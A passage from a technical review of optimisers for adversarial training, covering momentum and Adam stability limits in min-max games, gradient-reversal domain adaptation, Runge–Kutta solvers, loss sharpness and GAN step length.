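They proved convergence when the player that moves first has a momentum of −0.5 and the other has none, as long as the learning rate is not too high. On xy with η = 0.1, this setting brings the players to about a third of their starting distance from the solution in 1,000 steps. The entry for alternating updates with positive momentum is a conjecture that they supported with numerical tests. For simultaneous updates, they proved divergence for negative momentum down to −1/16 and observed it numerically for more negative values. Negative momentum acts like friction, but it is too weak to overcome the outward spiral when updates are simultaneous.

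Negative momentum can also help simultaneous updates when curvature already pulls the players towards equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues searched numerically for the best combination of momentum and learning rate for a single complex eigenvalue, and the best momentum was always negative unless the eigenvalue was purely imaginary.

They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST with alternating updates and the original zero-sum loss. They held the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied the discriminator's. Negative values generally gave better images and higher Inception Scores. They attribute this to negative momentum slowing the discriminator, which lets a more useful gradient reach the generator. This mechanism differs from damping the rotation, and the experiment does not separate their effects. They note that GAN researchers had been lowering momentum over the years, sometimes to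 zero.

### A learning-rate limit for Adam

Feng and colleagues extended the analysis to Adam itself, with simultaneous updates, the same settings for both players and no noise in the gradients. They considered a local Nash equilibrium whose game Jacobian has eigenvalues −a ± ib, where a is the pull inwards and b the speed of rotation. They proved that Adam converges to it from nearby if and only if, for every eigenvalue,

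η < 2√ε·(1 − β1²)·a / [(1 + β1²)(a² + b²) + 2β1(b² − a²)]

The result assumes that some eigenvalues have b larger than a, and that the interaction between the players reaches the directions that have curvature.

At the equilibrium the gradients are zero, so v̂ shrinks to zero and only ε is left in Adam's divisor. Feng and colleagues put ε inside the square root, so the divisor becomes √ε, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/√ε. This is why, with β1 = 0, the formula gives √ε times the limit for plain descent-ascent.

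For eigenvalues of −1 ± 10i and ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ at β1 = 0 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ at β1 = 0.9. The table compares these with the limits for minimisation when the largest curvature is 10.05, which is the magnitude of these eigenvalues.

| β1 | Largest η in the game | Largest η in minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
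| 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Raising β1 from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the limit by 19 in minimisation but divides it by 19 in the game. Lowering β1 below zero keeps raising the limit in this game until about −0.82, where the limit is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

PyTorch adds ε after taking the square root. The divisor at the equilibrium is then 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, so all these limits are 10,000 times lower. A larger ε raises the limits, as Feng and colleagues point out, but it also makes Adam more like SGD with momentum.

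GAN engineers commonly use learning rates around 10⁻⁴, far above any of these values, and many of their runs succeed because the limit only determines whether the players can settle exactly at the equilibrium, where the gradients are tiny. If they cannot, they move away, their gradients grow, and the larger divisor shortens their steps again. At η = 0.0002 in this game, the outward movement and the shortening of steps should balance when the gradients are roughly 0.01 in size with β1 = 0, and roughly 0.2 with β1 = 0.9. The players would then keep circling at that distance rather than diverge, and momentum would make the circle larger.

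Noise also changes the calculation, because gradients from small batches do not vanish at an equilibrium and v̂ settles near their variance. If every parameter's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01, then 0.01 replaces √ε, and the learning-rate limits become roughly 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ at β1 = 0 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at β1 = 0.9. Momentum still lowers the limit 19-fold, but the limits are now in the range that engineers use.

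In a game like xy, a and the limit are both zero, so Adam always diverges. No curvature stops the players from moving outwards, but because Adam's steps have a maximum length, the players' distance from the solution can grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Under simultaneous SGD, it grows exponentially. Adam's divergence does not contradict Gidel and colleagues' convergence proof for negative momentum, which requires alternating updates.

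### Lower β1 and higher β2 in GANs

The limit above does not depend on β2. To study its effect, Feng and colleagues derived equations for a continuous path that closely follows Adam's steps, as Rosca and colleagues had done for plain gradient steps. When the gradients are much larger than √ε, each parameter of the main model moves in proportion to

−∇θ f + (η/2)·K·∇θ(‖∇φ f‖₁ − ‖∇θ f‖₁)

divided by the size of its own gradient. Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and

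K = (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) − (1 + β2)/(1 − β2)

The adversary's equation has the same form. Each player increases the other's gradient when K is positive, which pushes the pair away from equilibrium, and reduces it when K is negative. A smaller β1 and a larger β2 both lower K, so they should lead to regions where the gradients are smaller. In minimisation there is no opponent, so only the player's own gradient term remains, and the advice for β1 and β2 is the reverse.

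Feng and colleagues tested this on GANs built with either a ResNet or a simpler convolutional network (CNN). They trained on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for both players. The table shows the final Inception Scores with β2 = 0.9, where higher is better.

| Network and data | β1 = 0.5 | β1 = 0.3 | β1 = 0 | β1 = −0.3 | β1 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
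| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.16 | 4.70 | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| ResNet, STL-10 | 4.45 | 4.86 | 6.45 | 7.18 | 6.88 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 | 6.32 | 6.80 | 7.01 | 6.76 |
| CNN, STL-10 | 6.78 | 7.18 | 7.59 | 7.79 | 7.52 |

Most of the gain came from lowering β1 to zero. Lowering it further to −0.3 clearly helped only the ResNet on STL-10. In the other cases, the difference between 0 and −0.3 was close to the reported spread of the scores or smaller. A β1 of −0.5 was always worse than −0.3.

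Raising β2 from 0.3 to 0.9 also improved the scores in all four cases, from 6.27 to 7.09 and from 5.57 to 7.19 for the ResNet, and from 6.28 to 7.01 and from 6.54 to 7.79 for the CNN. The paper gives β1 = 0 for these runs, but the scores at β2 = 0.9 match those for β1 = −0.3 in the table above almost exactly, so the runs probably used that value. In both sets of runs, better scores coincided with smaller gradients. The same pattern held for a different GAN trained on CelebA and scored by FID.

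The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their size. Lowering β1 from 0.5 to 0 changes K only from −16 to −18, but raised the ResNet's score on CIFAR-10 by 2.9 points. Raising β2 from 0.3 to 0.9 changes K from −1.3 to −18.5 and raised the score by 0.8 points. β1 must therefore also affect the score in some other way, perhaps through the faster rotation that momentum causes.

These experiments do not settle whether β2 should be 0.9 or the default of 0.999. The continuous path approximates training accurately only once the start of the run no longer noticeably affects Adam's averages. By the paper's formula, this takes about 160 steps at β2 = 0.9 and 17,000 at 0.999, with a learning rate of 0.0002. The noise-free theory also leaves out the risk from sudden jumps in the gradient. With β1 = 0, such a jump can produce a step of 31.6η at β2 = 0.999, compared with 3.2η at 0.9.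 Lowering β1 while leaving β2 at its default reduces the circling but removes much of the protection against these jumps.

### Why another proof says that Adam converges

Heusel and colleagues proved that GANs trained with Adam converge, which seems to contradict these results. They treat Adam as a heavy ball rolling over the loss surface with friction. The average of past gradients gives the ball its velocity, and friction gradually slows it to a stop. They argue this helps GANs because the ball rolls through the small dips that correspond to mode collapse and settles in wider valleys.

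Their proof's assumptions exclude the cases where Feng and colleagues find divergence. It assumes that the average squared gradient stays constant over time, which makes Adam's divisor nearly constant. Adam then becomes SGD with momentum and a fixed rescaling of each parameter. The proof also assumes that the learning rates shrink as Borkar's theorem requires, while β1 and β2 approach 1 at a matching pace. Feng and colleagues instead keep η, β1 and β2 fixed, give both players the same learning rate, and let the divisor shrink as the gradients vanish.

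The game xy also violates Borkar's condition that the discriminator converge when the generator is held fixed, because y keeps moving in the same direction forever if x is fixed at any nonzero value. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover this game, on which Adam always diverges.

Ordinary GAN training falls between the two analyses. Noise keeps the squared gradients from vanishing, so training is closer to Heusel and colleagues' assumption, but engineers usually keep β1 and β2 fixed, as Feng and colleagues do. In the experiments that varied momentum directly, low or negative values worked better.

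### Convergence on one side only

A GAN may not need to reach an equilibrium to be useful. Dou and Li (2021), in *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms*, trained GANs with Adam on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and recorded the size of each player's gradient. The generator's gradient shrank towards zero while the discriminator's stayed large, yet the generated images were good after 50,000 steps. If this is typical, successful runs do not settle at an equilibrium, so the conditions for settling at one matter less for image quality than they seem to.

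Dou and Li proved that this kind of convergence can happen with a modified algorithm. It uses AMSGrad, whose divisor can never shrink, which avoids the danger of the divisor fading with the gradients. Each player also takes a trial step and then updates using the gradient found there. The discriminator's learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√k at step k while the generator's stays fixed, so τ shrinks towards zero, whereas in Heusel and colleagues' theorem τ must grow without bound. The proofs differ in this way because they have different goals. Heusel and colleagues' proof needs a discriminator that keeps up with the generator, while Dou and Li's only has to show that the generator comes to rest.

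The proof requires a fixed target x⋆ for the generator such that, for any discriminator, a small step down the generator's gradient never leads away from x⋆. Dou and Li checked this on two small GANs, using the generator's final parameters as x⋆. The condition held throughout both runs, but the corresponding condition for both players together did not. The check is weaker than it looks, because the generator's own steps led to x⋆ and the check covers only the discriminators that arose in those runs.

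## Gradient-reversal training: the evidence for SGD

Researchers who train with gradient reversal usually choose SGD with momentum over Adam. Ganin and colleagues used SGD with momentum in the experiments that introduced the method. Two later studies compared the optimisers directly, and SGD did better in both, but neither showed that the adversary was the reason Adam did worse.

### The layer and its schedules

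The gradient-reversal layer has no parameters and sits between the encoder and the domain classifier. One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into features. Half the batch comes from a labelled source dataset and half from the unlabelled target dataset on which the classifier will be used.
2. The task head predicts labels for the source half. The layer passes all the features unchanged to the domain classifier, which predicts the dataset each one came from.
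3. Backpropagation gives the task head and the domain classifier the ordinary gradients of their own losses, so both learn to predict better.
4. Before the domain classifier's gradient reaches the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder adds the result to the task gradient.
5. A single optimiser updates all three networks.

An ordinary SGD routine can therefore train the whole network by minimising the sum of the two losses. Ganin and colleagues print this objective with a minus sign in front of the domain loss, which appears to be a slip. With the gradient-reversal layer in place, the minus sign would train the domain classifier to increase the domain loss and the encoder to reduce it.

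In their image experiments, λ and the learning rate η both depended on p, the fraction of training completed:

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

η = 0.01/(1 + 10p)^0.75

The momentum was 0.9. The last column below multiplies the two, which gives the rate at which the reversed gradient moves the encoder.

| p | λ | η | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.0074 | 0.0018 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.0059 | 0.0027 |
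| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The adversary's effect on the encoder is therefore strongest about a fifth of the way through training, and halves by the end. Ganin and colleagues start λ at zero to make the domain classifier less sensitive to noise early in training. The slow start also gives the classifier time to learn before the encoder is trained against it, since an untrained classifier's gradients are of no use to the encoder. They chose the learning-rate schedule for convergence and low error on the source data, but did not tune the λ schedule.

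Their general update rules also multiply the domain classifier's own step by λ, so it would not learn at λ = 0. In the image experiments they fixed that factor at 1 to make the domain classifier train as fast as the task head. They point out that using λ in both places and giving the domain classifier a learning rate of η/λ would be equivalent. So the learning-rate ratio τ stays at 1 while λ rises.

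### A learning-rate limit for three players

Acuna and colleagues, who count the encoder, task head and domain classifier as three players, illustrate the difference from a two-player game with

J = ½(x² + 4xy + y² − z²)

where x and y each minimise J and z maximises it. At zero, no player can gain by moving alone, so the point is an equilibrium for three players. If one player controlled both x and y, it could choose x = −1 and y = 1 and lower J from 0 to −1.

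The three-player view changes what counts as a solution, but not the updates. In this example, gradient descent would move away from the origin, because any difference between x and y grows. The paper's convergence results concern stricter equilibria, where the symmetric part of the game Jacobian pulls inwards in every direction. At such a point in the original gradient-reversal objective, the encoder and task head cannot improve even by moving together, so the point is a solution under both views.

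For a strict equilibrium whose game Jacobian has eigenvalues −a ± ib, with b larger than a, Acuna and colleagues derive the limit

η < 2a/(b² − a²)

The exact limit for simultaneous steps has a² + b² in the denominator. The paper's limit differs because it is derived by approximating the steps with a continuous path, but the two limits are nearly equal when b is much larger than a.

Their worked example has one parameter per network: x for the task head, y for the encoder and z for the domain classifier. The task loss is (x + y)², and the encoder minimises, while the domain classifier maximises, the additional term

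y² + 99yz − z²

The eigenvalues are −2 and −3 ± 98.97i. With a = 3 and b² = 9,796, the formula gives a learning-rate limit of 6/9,787, or about 0.00061. The paper's figure of 0.0062 is ten times too high. At a learning rate of 0.0062, the distance from the equilibrium would grow by about 16% per step, or by a factor of roughly two million over 100 steps. Even at the best learning rate, about 0.00031, plain gradient descent needs about 5,000 steps to reduce that distance tenfold.

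### Following the gradients more accurately

To relax this limit, Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which engineers and physicists use to solve differential equations. Let w hold the parameters of all three networks and v(w) the gradients of their respective losses. The second-order version, RK2, takes the step

w ← w − (η/2)·[v(w) + v(w − ηv(w))]

RK2 makes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and moves from the old point along the average of the old and new gradients. This cancels the largest error that pushes circling players outwards. On the game xy with η = 0.1, RK2 increases the distance from the solution by 1.3% in 1,000 steps, while plain simultaneous steps multiply it by 145. Extragradient also makes a trial step, but then uses only the new gradients. The fourth-order version, RK4, combines four sets of gradients.

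The paper's analysis finds no learning-rate limit for RK2, but it ignores the smaller errors that remain. Including them gives these limits for the worked example:

| Method | Gradient calculations per step | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.00061 |
| RK2 | 2 | 0.0067 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.011 |
| RK4 | 4 | 0.029 |

RK2 can therefore take steps eleven times longer than gradient descent for twice the computation.

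Acuna and colleagues first tested the methods on a small convolutional network trained on labelled MNIST digits to classify digits from another collection, USPS. They tried the same learning rates, schedules and values of λ for each method, with one random seed, and kept the settings with the best accuracy on USPS.

| Method | Accuracy on USPS (%) |
|---|---|
| Extragradient | 86.7 |
| Gradient descent | 90.0 |
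| Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum | 93.2 |
| Consensus optimisation | 93.8 |
| RK2 | 95.3 |
| RK4 | 95.9 |

Consensus optimisation adds a penalty on the size of all the players' gradients. Raising the weight of that penalty from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut accuracy to 91.6%.

Extragradient did worst because it could not train at learning rates above 0.006. The stability theory does not explain this limit. Plain gradient descent still trained at 0.3, and extragradient should be stable at 0.01 near any equilibrium where gradient descent is stable at 0.3. The cause may have been noise from small batches, dropout (which switches off random units during training), or behaviour far from an equilibrium.

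The next test was VisDA, in which a network learns from computer-generated images of objects and must classify real photographs. RK2 reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. With a stronger adaptation method, RK2 reached 76.4% in 10,500 steps, compared with 72.9% in 29,500 steps for Nesterov momentum. In a timing test, an RK2 step took 1.9 times as long as a momentum step. At that ratio, the RK2 run would still have taken about a third less time.

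In the VisDA runs, Acuna and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for momentum but raised RK2's learning rate to 0.2, so the gains combine the effects of the solver and the higher rate. On Amazon product reviews, where they also raised the learning rate tenfold, average accuracy rose from a baseline of 76.3%, taken from an earlier paper, to 78.1% with RK2 and 78.5% with RK4.

### Why Adam's lower limit is weak evidence

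Acuna and colleagues also looked for the highest learning rate at which each standard optimiser would train on the digits. They rank plain gradient descent as the most stable, Nesterov momentum second and Adam last. Adam diverged above 0.001, but the next rate they tried was 0.01, so Adam's limit may lie anywhere between the two. Their plot shows a highest usable rate of 0.3 for both other optimisers.

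These rates are not comparable, because Adam's step hardly depends on the size of the gradient. SGD at a rate of 0.3 and Adam at 0.001 take equal steps when a parameter's gradient is about 0.0033, and Adam takes the longer step when the gradient is smaller. A rate of 0.01 is also ten times Adam's usual default and might fail on these digits even without an adversary.

Acuna and colleagues' result shows that Adam needs a smaller learning rate than SGD, but not that it is less stable against an adversary. They do not report runs of both optimisers on the same network with λ = 0, which would show whether the adversary lowers Adam's learning-rate limit more than SGD's. They also do not report how far each optimiser can exceed its own best learning rate before diverging.

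The similar limits for plain gradient descent and Nesterov momentum are more informative, because both optimisers multiply the learning rate by a gradient. Nesterov momentum computes that gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum is carrying the parameters. With a momentum of 0.9, the largest stable rate falls to about two thirds of the plain one if curvature sets the limit, and to about 1/170 of it if fast rotation does. These figures assume the common implementation, which omits the factor 1 − β1. With that factor, rotation would still lower the limit 17-fold. Both optimisers trained at a learning rate of 0.3, so rotation probably did not set the limit on the digits.

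Momentum also improved accuracy on the digits, from 90.0% to 93.2%. On VisDA, plain gradient descent reached only 67.5% at a batch size of 128, about four points lower than with Nesterov momentum. The evidence for SGD in gradient-reversal training therefore supports using it with momentum, even though momentum makes circling worse in simple games.

### Sharp minima of the task loss

In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) propose a different reason for SGD's advantage, which is that it reaches less sharp minima of the task loss. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the task loss's matrix of second derivatives at the weights that training reached. They used Office-Home, which has 15,500 images in 65 classes and four styles, and a variant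 of gradient reversal in which the domain classifier also sees the task head's predictions. Adam reached sharper minima than SGD and made more errors on the target images.

This comparison shows that the choice of optimiser mattered in those runs, but not that sharpness was the reason. Switching to Adam also changes the step length and the effect of λ, and it enlarges the reversed gradient as the task gradient shrinks. The learning rate matters too, because plain gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, so an SGD run with a high learning rate has to find a flatter one. Rangwani and colleagues give SGD's learning rate, 0.01, but not Adam's.

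There was also a correlation within runs that used SGD. When a classifier was adapted from infographics to clipart, sharpness rose during training and accuracy on clipart fell. The infographics come from DomainNet, a dataset of 345 classes in several styles. For each source style, the table compares the main reported accuracies, averaged over four target styles, with the medians over the last five epochs. The last two columns are for smoothed training, which keeps the task loss flatter.

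| Source images | SGD, main result (%) | SGD, last five epochs (%) | Smoothed, main result (%) | Smoothed, last five epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 40.1 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| Infographics | 32.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| Paintings | 40.2 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Photographs | 43.9 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Sketches | 44.2 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 46.5 |

The SGD runs stayed stable with four of the five styles. With infographics, they ended more than seven points below the main result, so SGD does not guarantee stability either.

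The smoothed runs are an intervention on sharpness itself. They use sharpness-aware minimisation, which first shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises a chosen loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones, at the cost of one more gradient calculation per step. Minima where a small shift raises the loss a lot become less attractive. Rangwani and colleagues applied this to either loss or both while adapting from art to clipart:

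| Loss smoothed | Accuracy on clipart (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 54.3 |
| Task loss | 55.7 |
| Adversary's loss | 51.0 |
| Both | 54.9 |

Smoothing the task loss still raised accuracy in repeated runs with three seeds, from 53.9% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for each method. The gain was larger for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Across all twelve pairs of styles in Office-Home, average accuracy rose by 3.1 points with a transformer and 1.1 with a convolutional network. On VisDA, the transformer's accuracy averaged over classes rose from 79.6% to 84.5%.

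The benefit of smoothing seems to depend on the adversary. When Rangwani and colleagues trained transformers on the source data alone, smoothing lowered accuracy on the target data from 73.9% to 72.8% on Office-Home and from 69.5% to 67.1% on VisDA. A flat minimum is therefore not enough to make a classifier transfer better. They argue that smoothing helps adversarial training because a flatter task loss also makes the adversarial objective smoother, so each step reduces it more reliably.

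Smoothing the adversary's loss weakens the adversary. The domain classifier no longer steps in the direction that improves it fastest, and its accuracy falls, so the encoder learns less from it. Rangwani and colleagues support this with a theorem, but it only gives an upper limit on how much a smoothed step can lose, so the measured falls in accuracy are stronger evidence. They also found that smoothing a GAN's discriminator made the generated images worse.

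These results are compatible with the stabilising role of curvature in games, because more curvature helps only up to a point. The exact limit on the learning rate, 2a/(a² + b²), rises with the curvature a until a equals b, then falls. A flatter task loss can therefore help when a is already larger than b, which fits the similar limits for plain gradient descent and Nesterov momentum on the digits.

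The smoothing experiments all used SGD, so they show that reducing sharpness helps SGD, but not that sharpness explains Adam's higher error. One way to test that would be to smooth the task loss under Adam and check whether the gap to SGD closes.

### Gradient reversal with Adam in practice

Published examples of gradient reversal with Adam and its variants show both good results and large side effects. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) trained networks to answer questions about images. Such networks often guess from the question alone. In one popular dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is". To discourage guessing, they trained an adversary to predict the answer from the encoded question, and used gradient reversal to train the question encoder to make that prediction harder.

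The experiments used Adamax, a variant of Adam that divides by a decaying maximum of past gradients instead of a root mean square. The network and the adversary had separate optimisers, both with a learning rate of 0.001. For two versions of the data, the test sets had different common answers from the training sets. The table also includes scores on held-out questions with the same common answers as the training sets. In the delayed runs, λ started at zero and rose later.

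| Questions | No adversary | Gradient reversal | Delayed reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, different common answers | 37.9 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| Version 1, same common answers | 65.8 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Version 2, different common answers | 38.8 | 36.3 | 42.3 |
| Version 2, same common answers | 67.8 | 50.6 | 56.9 |

The gains on the test sets are probably somewhat overstated, because Grand and Belinkov had no separate validation data and chose their settings on those sets. The gains also came mainly from yes/no questions. On the first version's test set, the score on yes/no questions rose from 42.6 to 77.6, while the score on questions with more varied answers fell from 42.7 to 27.0.

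Much of the accuracy lost on familiar questions is probably due to a trade-off in the objective. The adversary is trained to predict the same answer as the main network, so an encoder that defeats it also has to discard useful parts of the question. For example, one network answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal. But an earlier implementation of the same idea lost only 1 to 4 points, and Grand and Belinkov could not explain the difference.

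Training was also unstable. One coefficient multiplied the adversary's loss, and another multiplied its gradient in the reversal layer. When the loss coefficient exceeded 1, many runs failed because their gradients exploded. Large values of one coefficient worked best with small values of the other. Adamax should produce this pattern because it cancels the loss coefficient in the adversary's own steps, so only the product of the two coefficients affects the encoder.

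The best schedule for the second version kept λ at zero for 2,000 steps and raised it over the next 4,000. This reduced gradient noise early in training and improved the scores on both kinds of question. Because the final coefficients were the same, some of the original drop in scores may have come from how training proceeded rather than from the objective. However, Grand and Belinkov stopped runs early, so the chosen network may have been saved before λ reached its full value. On the first version, the delay didn't help, and many runs with a short ramp diverged. Grand and Belinkov suggest that stronger biases in that version let the network overfit before the adversary took effect.

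Keeping the learning rate fixed throughout training lowered the ordinary network's score by 1.1 points but made training with the adversary much more stable. Grand and Belinkov did this to avoid a mismatch between the gradient scales of the two networks. They didn't test SGD, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have avoided the instability.

A more successful example with Adam comes from speech synthesis. In *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, Jung and Kim (2020) trained a network to read text aloud in many speakers' voices. They also trained an adversary to identify the speaker from the encoded text, and used gradient reversal with λ = 1 to penalise the text encoder for storing information about the voice. Six listeners rated resemblance to the intended speaker at 3.33 with the adversary and 2.38 without it, and naturalness at 3.04 with it and 2.17 without.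 Each listener heard only four sentences per system.

Jung and Kim used a learning rate of 0.0005 that decayed during training, with β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.9. These β values limit how far a parameter moves when its gradient jumps and stays large. Its longest step is about 1.7 times the learning rate, compared with 6.6 times at Adam's defaults. Jung and Kim also clipped gradients larger than 0.1, citing an earlier study's warning that unusual examples can produce very large gradients from the speaker classifier and destabilise the text encoder. They did not train without clipping or with other values of β1 and β2, so it is unclear which of these choices were necessary.

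## Generative adversarial networks: the evidence for Adam

GAN researchers usually train both networks with Adam, which Feng and colleagues still called the optimiser of choice in 2026. There is little theoretical reason to expect this preference, since Adam diverges on games like xy whatever its settings. The experiments suggest that Adam helps mainly because of the length of its steps, and that a GAN can produce good images without converging.

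Researchers learned by trial and error to keep momentum low. *Conjugate Gradient Method for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) traces the common setting of β1 = 0.5 to the original DCGAN work, which reported that it made training stable. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the image generator BigGAN, reports testing β1 values from 0.1 to 0.5 for the discriminator. These values had a mild regularising effect but did not improve results much, and higher values in either network "crippled training". In *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs* (2022), Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues note that many popular GANs work best without momentum. They therefore set β1 to zero in their analysis, so the advantage they found for Adam must come from its division by √v̂.

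### Step length and step direction

That division changes both how far a network's parameters move and in which direction. To separate the two effects, Jelassi and colleagues computed an SGD step and an Adam step at every update, then combined the length of one with the direction of the other. The version with Adam's length, which they call Ada-nSGDA, is

θ ← θ − η·‖A‖·g / (‖g‖ + ε)

where g is the gradient and A is Adam's step before multiplication by the learning rate η. The reverse combination, AdaDir, has SGD's length and Adam's direction.

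If two parameters have gradients of 100 and 0.01, SGD moves almost entirely along the first. Adam's first step moves both by η, so its length is 1.41η. Ada-nSGDA's step is also 1.41η long, but almost all of it is along the first parameter. AdaDir's step is 100η long and moves both parameters equally, so the second moves about 7,000 times as far as it would under SGD.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested normalised SGDA (nSGDA), which follows SGD's direction, but only the learning rate sets the length of its steps. They tuned each method's learning rates for the best FID. The WGAN-GP runs used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with five random seeds and 45,000 steps at a batch size of 64. The other runs trained StyleGAN2, a larger GAN, on photographs of faces (FFHQ) and churches (LSUN) at 128 × 128 pixels. These runs used three seeds and 2.6 million images, or about 81,000 steps at a batch size of 32.

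| Method | Step length | Direction | WGAN-GP | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-nSGDA | Adam's | SGD's | Matched Adam | Matched Adam |
| nSGDA | Constant | SGD's | Matched Adam | Worse than Adam |
| SGDA | SGD's | SGD's | FID about four times Adam's | Much worse than Adam |
| AdaDir | SGD's | Adam's | Diverged | Not reported |

On WGAN-GP, nSGDA's final FID was even 2 to 3 points lower than Ada-nSGDA's. AdaDir diverged after a single step, so the combination is unusable, but this does not show that Adam's direction is harmful with a sensible step length. Ada-nSGDA's result is more informative because it discards Adam's direction with no noticeable loss in performance.

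nSGDA can normalise the update for each layer separately or for a whole network. Layer-wise normalisation would preserve some of Adam's balance between layers, so its success alone could not rule out that balance as the cause. The whole-network version controls only the total distance each player moves. In further tests on WGAN-GP and DCGAN, both versions did about as well as Adam, and SGDA did much worse.

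StyleGAN2 seems to need a step length that varies during training. On WGAN-GP, the length of Adam's step was nearly constant after about ten steps, so a constant could replace it, but on StyleGAN2 it fluctuated considerably. StyleGAN2 also has a different generator and extra regularisation, either of which might explain why nSGDA failed there. Jelassi and colleagues stopped these runs before convergence, so the comparison does not show which method would be best after full training.

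### Why a fixed ratio can fail

To explain the advantage of normalised steps, Jelassi and colleagues analysed a small GAN whose real data consist of two points, or modes. These are unit vectors u₁ and u₂ that point in slightly similar directions. The generator has a set of vectors v and nearly always outputs one of them, so it succeeds if some point along u₁ and others along u₂. Each discriminator neuron has a weight vector w and outputs (w·X)³ for an input X.

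Early in training, the updates for one such neuron and one generator vector are roughly

w ← w + η_D·[(w·u₁)²·u₁ + (w·u₂)²·u₂]

v ← v + η_G·(v·w)²·w

where η_D and η_G are the discriminator's and generator's learning rates. If w grows tenfold without changing direction, the discriminator's step becomes 100 times longer and the generator's 1,000 times longer. The generator's speed relative to the discriminator's therefore rises tenfold, although neither learning rate has changed. A ratio that suits one stage of training will not suit another.

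In a simulation with SGDA, the discriminator neuron learned one mode in the first 20 steps while the generator barely moved. With the generator almost fixed, training the discriminator was an ordinary optimisation problem, whose best solution was the average direction u₁ + u₂. The discriminator drifted to that direction between steps 20 and 40. The generator then learned from it and produced the average, which is neither of the two real points.

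With normalised steps, both players keep moving at comparable speeds however large their gradients are. This lets the generator learn a mode during the short period when a discriminator neuron points along it, around step 25 in the simulation. Adam limits each player's step length in a similar way.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that SGDA fails on this problem at every pair of learning rates small enough for stable training. The generator's output either points along u₁ + u₂ or is almost unrelated to both modes. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which learning-rate ratios cause which failure, but in both, the generator fails to separate the modes at every ratio. With nSGDA and a slightly faster discriminator, the generator produces each mode with non-negligible probability.

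The theorem is strong evidence about the mechanism, but it covers only a very simple GAN. It also assumes a fixed ratio of learning rates, so it does not apply to a scheduler like Hazimeh and Ponomareva's, which changes the discriminator's rate as its loss changes.

### Good images without convergence

In the two-mode problem, SGDA reaches a point where the gradients almost vanish, but the generator has learned the wrong thing. Jelassi and colleagues found that convergence did not ensure good images in a real GAN either. They trained a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 100 epochs, using many combinations of learning rates. They measured convergence by dividing each player's gradient norm by its initial value and adding the two results. This sum is 2 at the start and would be zero at an equilibrium.

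The best images came from runs that did not converge, in which the discriminator's learning rate was between 0.1 and 1 times the generator's. In one configuration that performed well, the gradients stayed at about half their initial size, on average, across five seeds. At higher ratios, the gradients became smaller and the images worse.

This agrees with the theory that a faster discriminator makes convergence more likely, but shows that convergence is a poor target on its own. Small gradients may mean that the players have reached a bad equilibrium or, with the original GAN loss, that the discriminator is so confident that neither player has much left to learn from. Dou and Li's runs likewise produced good images without reaching a full equilibrium.

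The best range of learning-rate ratios depends on the network. It overlaps with the low ratios that Heusel and colleagues found for DCGAN, but BigGAN's developers tried all 49 pairs of seven learning rates and initially found that a ratio of 4 worked best at smaller batch sizes. At larger batch sizes, they halved both rates, which kept the ratio at 4.

### Gradient noise with heavy tails

Adam might also help because it limits the damage from occasional very large gradients. Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022), in *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, measured how often such gradients occur. They held the weights of a newly initialised GAN fixed, drew 1,000 batches, and recorded how far each batch's gradient was from the average. They counted the distances that were more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. About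 0.35% of values from a normal distribution fall there. Both WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2 had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and much heavier ones in some tests.

If rare large gradients are the problem, clipping them should help SGD. Clipping replaces g with

min(1, c/‖g‖)·g

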